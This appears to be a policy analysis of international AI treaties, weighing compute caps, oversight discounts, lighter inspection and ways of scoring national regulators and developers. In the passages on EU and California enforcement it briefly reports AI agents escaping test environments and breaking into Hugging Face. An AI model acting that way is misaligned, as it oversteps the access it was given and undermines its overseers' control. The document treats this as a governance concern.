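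Environmental policy has a similar problem. Bornstein and Bedi point out that credit schemes, unlike cap-and-trade, don't limit total emissions, so emissions can keep rising as an economy grows. A cap on oversight-adjusted units does limit the adjusted total, but it doesn't limit risk if the oversight scores are too generous.

The problem disappears when the duty is a payment. Suppose A runs 60 units and pays $1 million for each adjusted unit. With an assessed factor of 0.6, it pays $36 million. If the true factor is 0.8, it should have paid $48 million, so the error costs the treaty's budget $12 million. A's risk is 48 either way, because the bill doesn't determine how many chips A may run. The fee might discourage A from building, but only if it were a substantial part of the cost of compute, and a discount would then weaken that effect.

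The treaty would also need to set its reporting threshold in raw units, even though a state that files a shorter report because of a generous score gains no permission to train anything. If every state above 50 units had to report its large training runs, a discount that lowered State A from 60 to 36 would exempt the biggest developer.

### The mistakes in a raw count

Supporters of a discount can reply that raw counts are wrong too, because they treat careless and careful developers alike. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that safety managers in other industries distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any precautions, from residual risk, which remains after them. Raw compute is at best a guide to inherent risk, but people abroad face the residual risk. An estimate can also be useful even if it is imprecise. Mehta notes that bank regulators weight assets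 by estimated risk and find the results useful.

The reply is right about accuracy, but the direction of the error matters. As long as precautions don't make matters worse, ignoring them can only overstate the danger, while a discount for them can overstate or understate it. Under a cap, overstating the danger means A loses compute it could have used safely, but the rest of the world is no less safe. This argument is weaker for a bill, because charging A for 60 units when its risk is 36 is unfair to A, gives it no reason to improve and doesn't make anyone safer.

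Even for a cap, the comparison is closer than the volume effect suggests, because negotiators could lower the cap when they introduced the discount. Suppose States A and B have true factors of 0.6 and 0.9, and each builds up to its limit. A raw cap of 60 allows 120 units of compute in total, with a combined risk of 90 (36 from A and 54 from B). An adjusted cap of 45 allows A 75 units and B 50. The combined risk is still 90, but the two countries can run 5 more units of compute, and more of the total is in A, the more careful country. If the scorers are wrong and A's true factor is 0.8, the combined risk is 105, which is 3 more than under the raw cap. Both differences are small, provided negotiators do lower the cap, and A would certainly press them to leave it at 60.

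Heim and Koessler's position is difficult to reconcile with a hard cap on raw compute. They recommend lighter and more provisional duties when the proxy is crude, and they would not generally let compute alone determine which safeguards a model needs. By that standard, raw compute is a good basis for requiring reports and further scrutiny, but a poor one for a ban. Yet the volume effect makes raw counting most valuable for a ban or cap. Scher and colleagues accept a crude limit because they think setting it too high could lead to human extinction. Negotiators with more modest fears would find it harder to justify stopping a careful developer at the same point as a careless one.

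A treaty could try to cap risk directly instead of using proxies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit the existential risk that each frontier company may create to, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. Careful companies could then do more than careless ones without a separate discount. But if regulators also promised that delays would end by a certain date, they would need to estimate how quickly safety research would progress. They would have to plan for the slowest rate they couldn't rule out, which could be close to zero if Scher and colleagues are right about the state of alignment research.

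## The case for a minimum standard with lighter inspection as the reward

Under the third position, a state would have to regulate its AI developers to a minimum standard before it could take full part in an agreement. Good regulation would not reduce the state's duties, but it would earn the state fewer inspections. The minimum standard comes from AI governance proposals, and the reward from nuclear inspection.

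### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. To pass, a country would have to write the international standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them. Its own regulator would deal with the companies. One reason for this arrangement is that international inspectors could learn trade secrets while examining a leading laboratory, and rival states might then get hold of them.

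Trager and colleagues sketch one possible form for the standards, based on licences. Developers would need a licence for each model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, and would have to describe the training data, hardware and procedure to the regulator beforehand. Companies that train on a large scale would also need a general licence, which would depend on their security and their record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies.

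A country without a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, though it would still have to punish offenders itself. Trager and colleagues expect this to cost a small state less than building its own agency. Outside monitoring may also be more convincing. They recall that Hans Blix, when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared his inspectors to a lift company, because people might not trust a sign saying that the lift's owner had inspected it himself.

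Trade restrictions would enforce the standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, because each government in a treaty usually hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. A government that failed to punish would then risk losing its own certificate. However, such a strict agreement is harder to start, and if one large market left, others could follow, weakening it for everyone.

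International oversight of aviation, shipping and money laundering controls already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to governments. The US aviation regulator, for example, can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short. The International Maritime Organization also audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fail. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, checks whether authorities enforce their laws and puts weak performers on a black or grey list.

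Some evidence suggests that trade makes treaties work. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had not had their intended effects, but those with trade or finance provisions did better. But AI would be harder to police at the border than ships or planes. A port official can see which flag a ship flies, but not which country's model helped design a car part. Trager and colleagues accept that software is difficult to control and export rules would have to evolve. They also leave out military AI, so a certificate would not cover all the chips in a national count.

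A certification scheme wouldn't need every country at the start. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could agree on partial standards and use their trade policies to draw in the rest.

### Withholding chips and pausing models

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes enforcing safety rules by controlling access to a single product, the most advanced chips. An International AI Agency would set the rules and monitor whether countries and their companies followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of these chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with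 IAEA safeguards. A country that lost access to chips could regain it by complying.

Chips suit this purpose because they go out of date within a few years, so no country can rely on a stockpile for long. Their supply chain also runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough for a basic register of who owns the chips.

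Belfield also lists the plan's risks. Countries would have more reason to smuggle chips, make their own or find ways to train models with less compute. Big importers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent a club that decides who may buy. Belfield thinks the more likely outcome is an agency of US allies without China, one of the two leading AI powers. The threat of losing access to chips would also be weak against a country that designs them. If State A were that country, others could cut it off only if its partners in the supply chain turned against it.

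In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that puts its conditions on models and developers. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose a compute threshold and decide how to count compute towards it. Public examiners would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to ensure that development paused.

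No country or company could earn a higher threshold through good behaviour. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt even an international research institute, although several earlier proposals would. Ideally, they would also cover military models, and they think the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective.

| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues |
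|---|---|---|---|
| What has to pass | A country's laws and its ability to enforce them | A country's regulation, with checks on companies and data centres | Each model above the threshold, and its developer |
| Who judges | International AI Organization | International AI Agency | AI safety institutes and accredited private auditors |
| Cost of failing | Lost trade in AI products, and perhaps in chips | No large purchases of advanced chips | A pause in development |

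Auditing models doesn't entirely remove the need to judge foreign regulators. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get the deepest access only to models built in its own country. Other governments would then have to accept its findings, and their willingness would depend on how much they trusted that country's oversight. Scholefield and colleagues also quote the UK institute's warning that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

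### How nuclear inspectors reward good oversight

In all three plans, the reward for passing is permission to trade, to buy chips or to keep training. The IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, offers the smaller reward of lighter routine inspection. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), which contains the IAEA's standard terms, requires a state to keep its own accounts of its nuclear material. Paragraph 81 makes the effectiveness of that accounting system one of the criteria for deciding how much routine inspection a facility needs.

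National accounting systems can differ widely in effectiveness, according to the IAEA, so the criterion is more than a formality. Since 2004, states have been able to ask for a review by IAEA staff and outside experts to help them improve their systems, according to the IAEA (2021).

Nuclear accounts are easier to judge than AI regulation. Inspectors can check a state's uranium records by measuring what is in the store. They could check a chip register in a similar way, but they cannot measure the quality of a safety test. The nuclear precedent therefore supports rewarding a state for accurate compute records more strongly than for good supervision of its laboratories.

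The IAEA later went further and tailored its inspections to each state. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains that this approach considers a state's nuclear activities as a whole instead of applying a fixed routine to each facility. In five years the agency had taken on 14% more nuclear material and another 136 facilities and other locations. Tailoring would help it manage this growing workload by letting inspectors concentrate on the sensitive stages of nuclear fuel production and skip visits that added little.

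By August 2014, 53 states had tailored inspection plans. Before inspections became lighter, each state had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places, and the IAEA had then concluded that all of the state's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Six factors shape a plan, including the state's accounting system, its cooperation and the IAEA's experience there. These factors are meant to identify practical problems, not to grade states. The approach did not change any state's legal obligations, so a well-run state still had to account for its material.

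Some member states had doubts and raised questions at IAEA board meetings in September 2013, and the agency held six technical meetings with members the following year. The IAEA did not name those states in its overview, but its promises of consistent and "non-discriminatory" treatment suggest that unequal treatment was a concern. Those promises apply among states with the same type of agreement. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have voluntary agreements under which inspectors cover only selected facilities, and this lighter inspection reflects their power more than good accounting of nuclear material.

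Outsiders have also struggled to tell whether lighter inspection is still good enough. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, pointed out that inspectors still had minimum goals for how much missing material they should be able to detect and how soon. However, the IAEA's annual reports no longer showed whether inspectors met those goals. If an AI treaty body also left such results out of its reports, B and C would have to take its word that A's lighter inspections worked.

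### Lighter inspection for State A

Suppose the pass mark is a safety score of 0.5. State A scores 0.8 and passes. B scores 0.2 and C scores 0.1, so both fail. Inspectors visit B and C every month but A only every three months. All three keep their full duties, so A may run no more than the cap of 60 units. The discount described earlier would have let it run 100.

The difference matters most if the scorers are wrong. Under the discount, A would keep its 40 extra units even after the scorers corrected an over-generous score. Under lighter inspection, a mistaken pass would allow A no extra compute, but A could break the rules unnoticed for up to three months instead of one, if inspectors spot any violation when they visit. The treaty body could reverse the mistake by returning to monthly visits.

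Inspecting every three months instead of every month can still be dangerous. The 53,000 A100 chips that could reach 10²⁵ operations in a week could do roughly 4 × 10²⁵ in a month and 1.3 × 10²⁶ in three. A wrongly certified state could finish a secret run three times as large as monthly visits would allow before anyone looked. Even monthly visits would miss a run of 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would need to base the longest safe interval between visits on how quickly a state could complete a forbidden run, however good its regulator.

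Remote checks could cover some of the time between visits. Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run. A state that passed could have fewer visits while these checks continued.

Lighter inspection also divides the bill differently. Suppose full inspection costs $1 million per unit, or $100 million in total, and passing the minimum standard halves the inspection work needed in A. The total falls to $70 million, and the three states still split it by raw compute.

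| State | Full inspection of everyone | Discount with d at 0.5 | Lighter inspection of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | $49.7 million | $42 million |
| B | $30 million | $37.2 million | $21 million |
| C | $10 million | $13.1 million | $7 million |

A saves more than it would under the discount, and B and C save as well, because fewer visits reduce the total cost, while the discount only shifts costs from A to the others. If the treaty body instead spent the freed $30 million on extra visits to B and C, no country's bill would fall, but inspectors would spend more of their time where oversight was weakest.

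Companies may care more about privacy than about fees. Belfield writes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers would presumably also welcome fewer foreign inspectors in their data centres. But a government that planned to cheat would welcome this too, and the more it had to hide, the more it would value the reward. An AI treaty could partly address this problem by following the IAEA's sequence and requiring a state to register its chips and accept remote checks before inspectors visited less often.

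### Incentives around the pass mark

A pass mark makes small differences in scores matter a great deal. Under the discount, a rise in A's score from 0.49 to 0.51 would lower its adjusted figure only from 45.3 to 44.7. With a pass mark, the same rise would cut its inspections from twelve a year to four. If the scorers were accurate only to within 0.1, any state whose true score lay between 0.4 and 0.6 could either pass or fail, and its diplomats would have good reason to dispute even a difference of 0.01.

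But the jump also gives small states a reason to improve. Suppose each state pays for its own inspections, and raising its score by 0.1 costs $1 million a year, as in the earlier example. C would spend $4 million to reach 0.5 and save $5 million on inspections, while B would spend $3 million and save $15 million. Under a discount with a fixed fee of $1 million per unit, C had no financial reason to improve. However, a state gets the reward only when it reaches 0.5. If B ran out of money or political support at 0.4, it would have spent $2 million and saved nothing on inspections.

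A, by contrast, has an incentive to let its score fall from 0.8 to 0.5, because it would save $3 million a year on its regulator and still qualify for lighter inspection. It would probably keep a small margin above 0.5 in case of a harsh assessment, but the treaty would give it no reason to stay at 0.8.

Negotiators could add more grades, each with somewhat fewer visits than the one below it. That would make the jump smaller and give A a reason to keep its score up, but it would require the fine scoring that a pass-or-fail test is supposed to avoid. Raising the standard every few years might work better, because a state that had only just passed would risk failing the next time. Trager and colleagues already want the standards to keep pace with advances in AI, though they worry more about outdated rules than about complacent states.

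A single average score would also be a poor test of minimum standards. A state could score 1 for its laws and 0 for enforcement, and pass with an average of 0.5 without ever inspecting a laboratory. Trager and colleagues would require both suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. A treaty could similarly set a minimum for each part of the score, so that good laws could not make up for a lack of enforcement.

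### Failing a powerful state

The system would face its hardest test if State A fell short of the standard. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, every certified country would then have to stop importing products that relied on A's AI. Because A has 60% of the compute in the example, it might supply much of what their businesses use, so the ban would hurt them too. Officials would be under heavy pressure to find that A had passed.

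A would probably also help run the organization that judged it. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest that a similar rule might help reconcile powerful states' interests. Powerful states might not join without such influence, but they could also use it to protect themselves from an unfavourable verdict.

The pressure could start earlier, when negotiators write the standard. In 2023 Trager and colleagues expected domestic regimes that combined licensing and liability to emerge in the coming years. Trump has since revoked even the US federal order that required developers to report their largest training runs. Negotiators who wanted the United States to join would be tempted to set a standard it already met. If every important state received a certificate automatically, the certificate would not justify lighter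 inspection.

A milder penalty for failing would ease some of this pressure. If the only consequence were monthly visits instead of quarterly ones, officials could fail A without starting a trade war. States with weak oversight could also stay in the agreement. In the example, B and C hold 40 of the 100 units, so expelling them would leave inspectors unable to check two-fifths of the world's compute. The treaty could keep trade bans for countries that refuse inspection altogether. Countries would then have to accept inspection to take part, and the quality of their oversight would determine only how often inspectors came.

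## Whether a state's AI regulation can be scored

A discount and a minimum standard both need someone to judge how well a state regulates its AI developers. It is easy to check whether a law exists and fairly easy to count a regulator's staff. It is much harder to turn those facts into a number that a rival government would accept.

### Seven things to rate

A scorer could split domestic oversight into seven parts. Four are in the text of the law: the developers and activities it covers, its binding duties, the powers it gives inspectors, and the penalties for breaking it. The other three concern how officials apply it: whether the regulator has expert staff, whether those staff are independent of the developers, and what they have done when companies broke the rules.

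Belfield sorts the duties into four groups: notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing security measures, reporting large data centres and big foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. Each can become stricter over time. Notification, for instance, could become a requirement to get approval before training starts. A scorer might give a state 0 for no duty in a group, 0.5 for a duty to inform the government and 1 for a duty to get its permission. A state that required only notification and the sharing of test results would average 0.25 across the four groups.

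How a scorer combines the ratings can matter as much as the ratings themselves. Suppose a perfect score halves a state's measured compute, and State A, with 60 units, gets 0.9 for its law as written and 0.3 for its law as applied. Averaging the ratings gives 0.6, which lowers A's figure to 42. Using the lower rating gives 51, so scorers who agree on the facts can still differ by 9 units. Using the lower rating is safer, but it penalizes a country like Britain, which has skilled testers at its AI Security Institute but no law requiring developers to submit models to them.

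### Europe's powers and their use

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The office can demand documents, test a model with access to its source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

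The office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026) reported 36 staff in the evaluation unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, while tportal reported 37 in *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* ("Brussels puts the brakes on the most powerful companies"). The Commission told the European Parliament that more than 40 of the office's 140-odd staff worked in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

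Those counts are close enough to use in a treaty, but it is harder to decide what to compare them with. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030. By that standard the office has about a quarter of the staff it needs, but a scorer who compared it with other countries' AI regulators might give it a high mark.

The EU AI Act's enforcement record is short. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training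 data.

On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. In the best-known case, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) ("Brussels questions OpenAI and Anthropic again about AI incidents").

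By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these rules. Christoph points out that when the EU began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it also fined nobody in the first year, though it opened cases within months. A scorer therefore has to decide whether four months without a fine means patience, weakness or good behaviour by the companies.

Two honest raters could also give the EU AI Act quite different scores for scope, because what it covers is open to dispute. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act generally exempts testing that companies do before release, so it was unclear whether it covered the Hugging Face break-in, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

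A high score for duties may also overstate how much officials know. In an open letter described in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

### California, New York, Illinois and the White House

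California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and then checks their claims. California is still working out which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

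| Part | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Strictest duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Binding duties | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| Inspection powers | Demand documents, test models, see source code | Receive companies' reports and risk summaries |
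| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Expert staff | About 40 in the safety unit | Split between the emergency office and the attorney general |
| Independence | Companies assess their own models, with outside testers for the most capable | Companies write their own frameworks |
| Enforcement record | Requests for information | No known penalty |

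Independence is hard to rate because there are so few experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the Office of Emergency Services. These moves are not evidence of bias. A strict rule against links with developers would disqualify many of the people who understand the technology, but a lax one would make the rating meaningless.

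Details in the statute can also change the score. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

California is nevertheless investigating that break-in. Its attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A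 scorer who counted only enforcement of AI statutes might give neither state credit for these actions.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and California's SB 53 as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it has no enforcement record to rate. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers gain some protection against lawsuits. If a state adopted such a scheme, a scorer would have to rate the certifiers as well as the government.

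The heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump in Washington on 29 September that promises "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, so it should score zero for binding duties and penalties. If the companies keep their promises, the improvement should raise the rating of developer practice but not the rating of domestic oversight, since that would count the same precaution twice.

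### One score for a federation

The United States regulates frontier AI mostly through its states, but the federal government would sign the treaty and would then be claiming credit for laws it has tried to remove. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

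Suppose State A is a federation with no national AI law. One province regulates well and scores 0.7, while the others have no rules. Companies based in that province own 45 of A's 60 units of compute, but only 12 of those 45 units are in data centres there. The scorer could combine these facts into a score for A in several ways.

| What counts | A's score | Adjusted metric |
|---|---|---|
| National law only | 0 | 60 |
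| Provincial law, by where the chips are | 0.14 | 55.8 |
| Provincial law, by where the owners are based | 0.525 | 44.3 |
| The strictest provincial law, if all developers follow it everywhere | 0.7 | 39 |

The last method is less generous than it looks. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard among California, New York and Illinois, which could make it a national standard in practice. But no official could force a company outside those states' reach to keep following it. Counting by owner seems fairest for a law like SB 53, which places duties on developers, while counting by location makes more sense for a law that provides for inspections of data centres. The treaty would have to specify the method before anyone knew which one favoured their country.

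The score might also soon be out of date. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations and would originally have barred states from adding new duties in three areas, including incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Such a national minimum would make scoring much easier, because every developer would face at least the same duties. State governors want something similar, with the federal government overseeing national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

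According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but it is unclear what AI law they will pass.

### China's rules

China has had binding national rules for generative AI since August 2023. Companies must assess the security of public services that could influence public opinion, and register the algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A scorer worried about dangerous models inside a laboratory would therefore mark China down for scope, much as the EU loses marks for exempting testing.

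China's regulator reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI. The campaign dealt largely with matters such as fake content and fraud, so the count is little evidence of how well China controls catastrophic risks. A score based only on the number of enforcement actions would still put China far ahead of the EU. Enforcement through campaigns can also be uneven, since local officials may go easy on a company that brings jobs and prestige to their region.

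Requiring regulators to be independent of government would also create a diplomatic problem, because Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and China would fail whatever its inspectors did. Independence from developers is a fairer test, though still a difficult one when the state is promoting the industry. The IAEA inspects in China by checking material and records rather than constitutional arrangements, even though the country's civil nuclear regulator is part of a ministry. Someone scoring AI regulation could likewise ask Chinese officials to show what they found in a laboratory and what the company changed as a result.

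### What existing country rankings measure

Several organisations already rank countries on AI governance, but none measures quite what a discount for strong oversight would require. An index by a Fudan University centre in Shanghai put the United States first and China second in July 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The index covers risk management alongside balanced growth and the sharing of AI's benefits. A country can rank high on such an index with little binding regulation. The United States came first while its federal government was trying to override state AI laws.

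Another index, from 2025, is closer to the subject. It rates 40 countries under six headings, including safety institutions, safety research and preparation for threats to human existence. The United States, Britain and China came first, second and third, so the two indices' rankings of the leading powers are broadly similar. Further down, the results are odd. France came 8th and Belgium 39th, although the same EU Act applies in both, and Saudi Arabia came 11th, ahead of Sweden in 31st. An index can reasonably reward a country for research or for attending summits, but a treaty that used the total score would also lower the country's measured contribution to AI risk for those things.

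Rankings can also shift quickly. In a different 40-country index, the United States and China swapped places between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The swap might mean little if their scores were close, but the two governments would surely argue about it under a treaty.

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to separating binding rules from non-binding ones. In the Global South, the average number of responsible-AI topics covered by national frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7. But 78% of framework cases there were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. A score that counted topics would show an 88% improvement for the Global South, even though much of it came from non-binding frameworks.

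### Money laundering and the carbon border levy

A law's text doesn't show whether anyone uses it, so the Financial Action Task Force gives each country two sets of ratings for its defences against money laundering. It grades the country's laws against 40 recommendations, and separately grades 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and confiscate their profits. Assessors from other countries visit and ask for cases and statistics.

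The two sets of ratings can be far apart. In a 2022 review, the Task Force found that 76% of countries had put its recommendations into law satisfactorily, up from 36% a decade earlier. For transparency of company ownership, 52% of the countries assessed had the necessary laws and structures, but only 9% were using them effectively. If AI regulation followed the same pattern, a scorer who only read laws would pass nearly six times as many countries as were using their laws effectively.

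Copying the Financial Action Task Force's way of assessing countries would be slow. Each assessment takes more than a year, and even in the current round a country can expect one only about every six years. Its assessors can also count convictions and confiscated money, while AI regulators have produced few comparable results so far.

The European Union's carbon border levy takes a stricter approach to foreign regulation. It applies to imports such as steel and cement, and is meant to make importers pay the same price for carbon as producers inside the EU. If an exporter has already paid a carbon tax or bought emission permits at home, the importer can deduct that payment. For example, if the EU price is €80 a tonne and the exporter paid €30, the importer owes €50. If the exporter's government refunded €10 of the €30, the importer owes €60.

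The importer gets no deduction for the cost of following other environmental rules, such as a requirement to install cleaner furnaces. A carbon payment has a receipt and a price per tonne, but officials would have to estimate how much a furnace rule cost and how much of that was for cutting carbon. European producers also follow many environmental rules without a discount on their carbon permits, so a deduction for foreign rules would favor importers.

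A safety discount would give credit for the kind of regulation that the EU's carbon levy doesn't credit directly. The EU can leave it out because a good furnace rule still lowers the bill by reducing the tonnes of carbon on which the levy is charged. AI safeguards don't reduce the number of chips, so a treaty that copied the levy but counted chips instead of carbon would give effective regulation no credit. A treaty could still follow the levy in requiring evidence, by crediting only precautions with a record that outsiders can check, such as a completed inspection or a delayed release.

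### What disagreement between raters costs

Imagine several teams of raters, all competent, who place State A's safety score anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0. A's adjusted figure then runs from 42 down to 30. The spread of 12 units is larger than State C's entire compute of 10. In general:

spread = Q × d × gap between raters

The same gap of 0.4 would move C's figure by only 2 units, so disagreement matters most for the countries with the most compute. The effect also depends on the duty. This table keeps B at 27 adjusted units and C at 9.5, and uses the $100 million shared bill and the cap of 40 from earlier examples.

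| A's safety score | A's adjusted metric | A's share of the bill | Real compute allowed at a cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 42 | $53.5 million | 57.1 units |
| 0.8 | 36 | $49.7 million | 66.7 units |
| 1.0 | 30 | $45.1 million | 80 units |

The choice of rater can lower A's bill by $8.4 million a year, which is annoying but tolerable for B and C. It can also raise A's cap by almost 23 units of compute, more than two-thirds of B's total.

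Some disagreements over scores would partly cancel out when countries split a bill. If a generous team added 0.4 to every country's score, A's figure would fall from 42 to 30, B's from 27 to 21 and C's from 9.5 to 7.5. A's share of the bill would drop only from $53.5 million to $51.3 million, because everyone's figure had fallen. Under a cap, nothing would cancel out, because each country's figure is compared with a fixed limit. The generous and strict teams would still rank the three countries in the same order, so agreement between rankings doesn't show that the scores are good enough for a cap.

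### How to test the scorers

A treaty body could test the method before any treaty obligation depended on it. It would collect the laws, budgets, staff lists and enforcement records of, say, ten regulatory regimes up to a fixed date. At least three teams would score every regime separately from this same evidence: one chosen by the United States, one by China and one by countries with little AI of their own. Each team would submit its scores before seeing the others'. For A's figure to vary by no more than 3 units, or 5% of its compute, the teams' scores for A would have to be within 0.1 of each other. Negotiators should set that limit before the scoring starts, because afterwards each government will know which result it prefers.

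The file should include a few invented regimes, such as one with excellent laws but no inspectors. If the teams gave that regime a high score, the method would be giving credit for laws regardless of whether anyone enforced them. A second round a year later, with new raters and an updated file, would show whether scores changed because regulation had changed or only because the raters were different.

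Agreement among the teams wouldn't be enough, since they might all believe the same flattering documents. The scores should also predict something the raters couldn't see. Virkkunen's admission about the press suggests one measure, which is the share of serious incidents that the regulator knew about before they became public. That share should be larger for regulators with high scores. Serious incidents may be too rare to test the scores quickly, so the treaty body could add drills. With a company's secret cooperation, it could stage a small breach of the reporting rules and count the days until the regulator noticed.

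## Whether developers' safety practice can be scored and combined into a national figure

Good laws lower risk only if they change what developers do, so a national safety score also has to rate the developers. Several organisations already publish such ratings. They broadly agree on which companies are the most careful but disagree on how careful those companies are, and the size of a discount depends on the latter.

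### Three published ratings

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks), existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven experts graded the companies, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, whose plan for certifying countries was discussed earlier. They used public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

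Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The grades use evidence up to 3 June, so they don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

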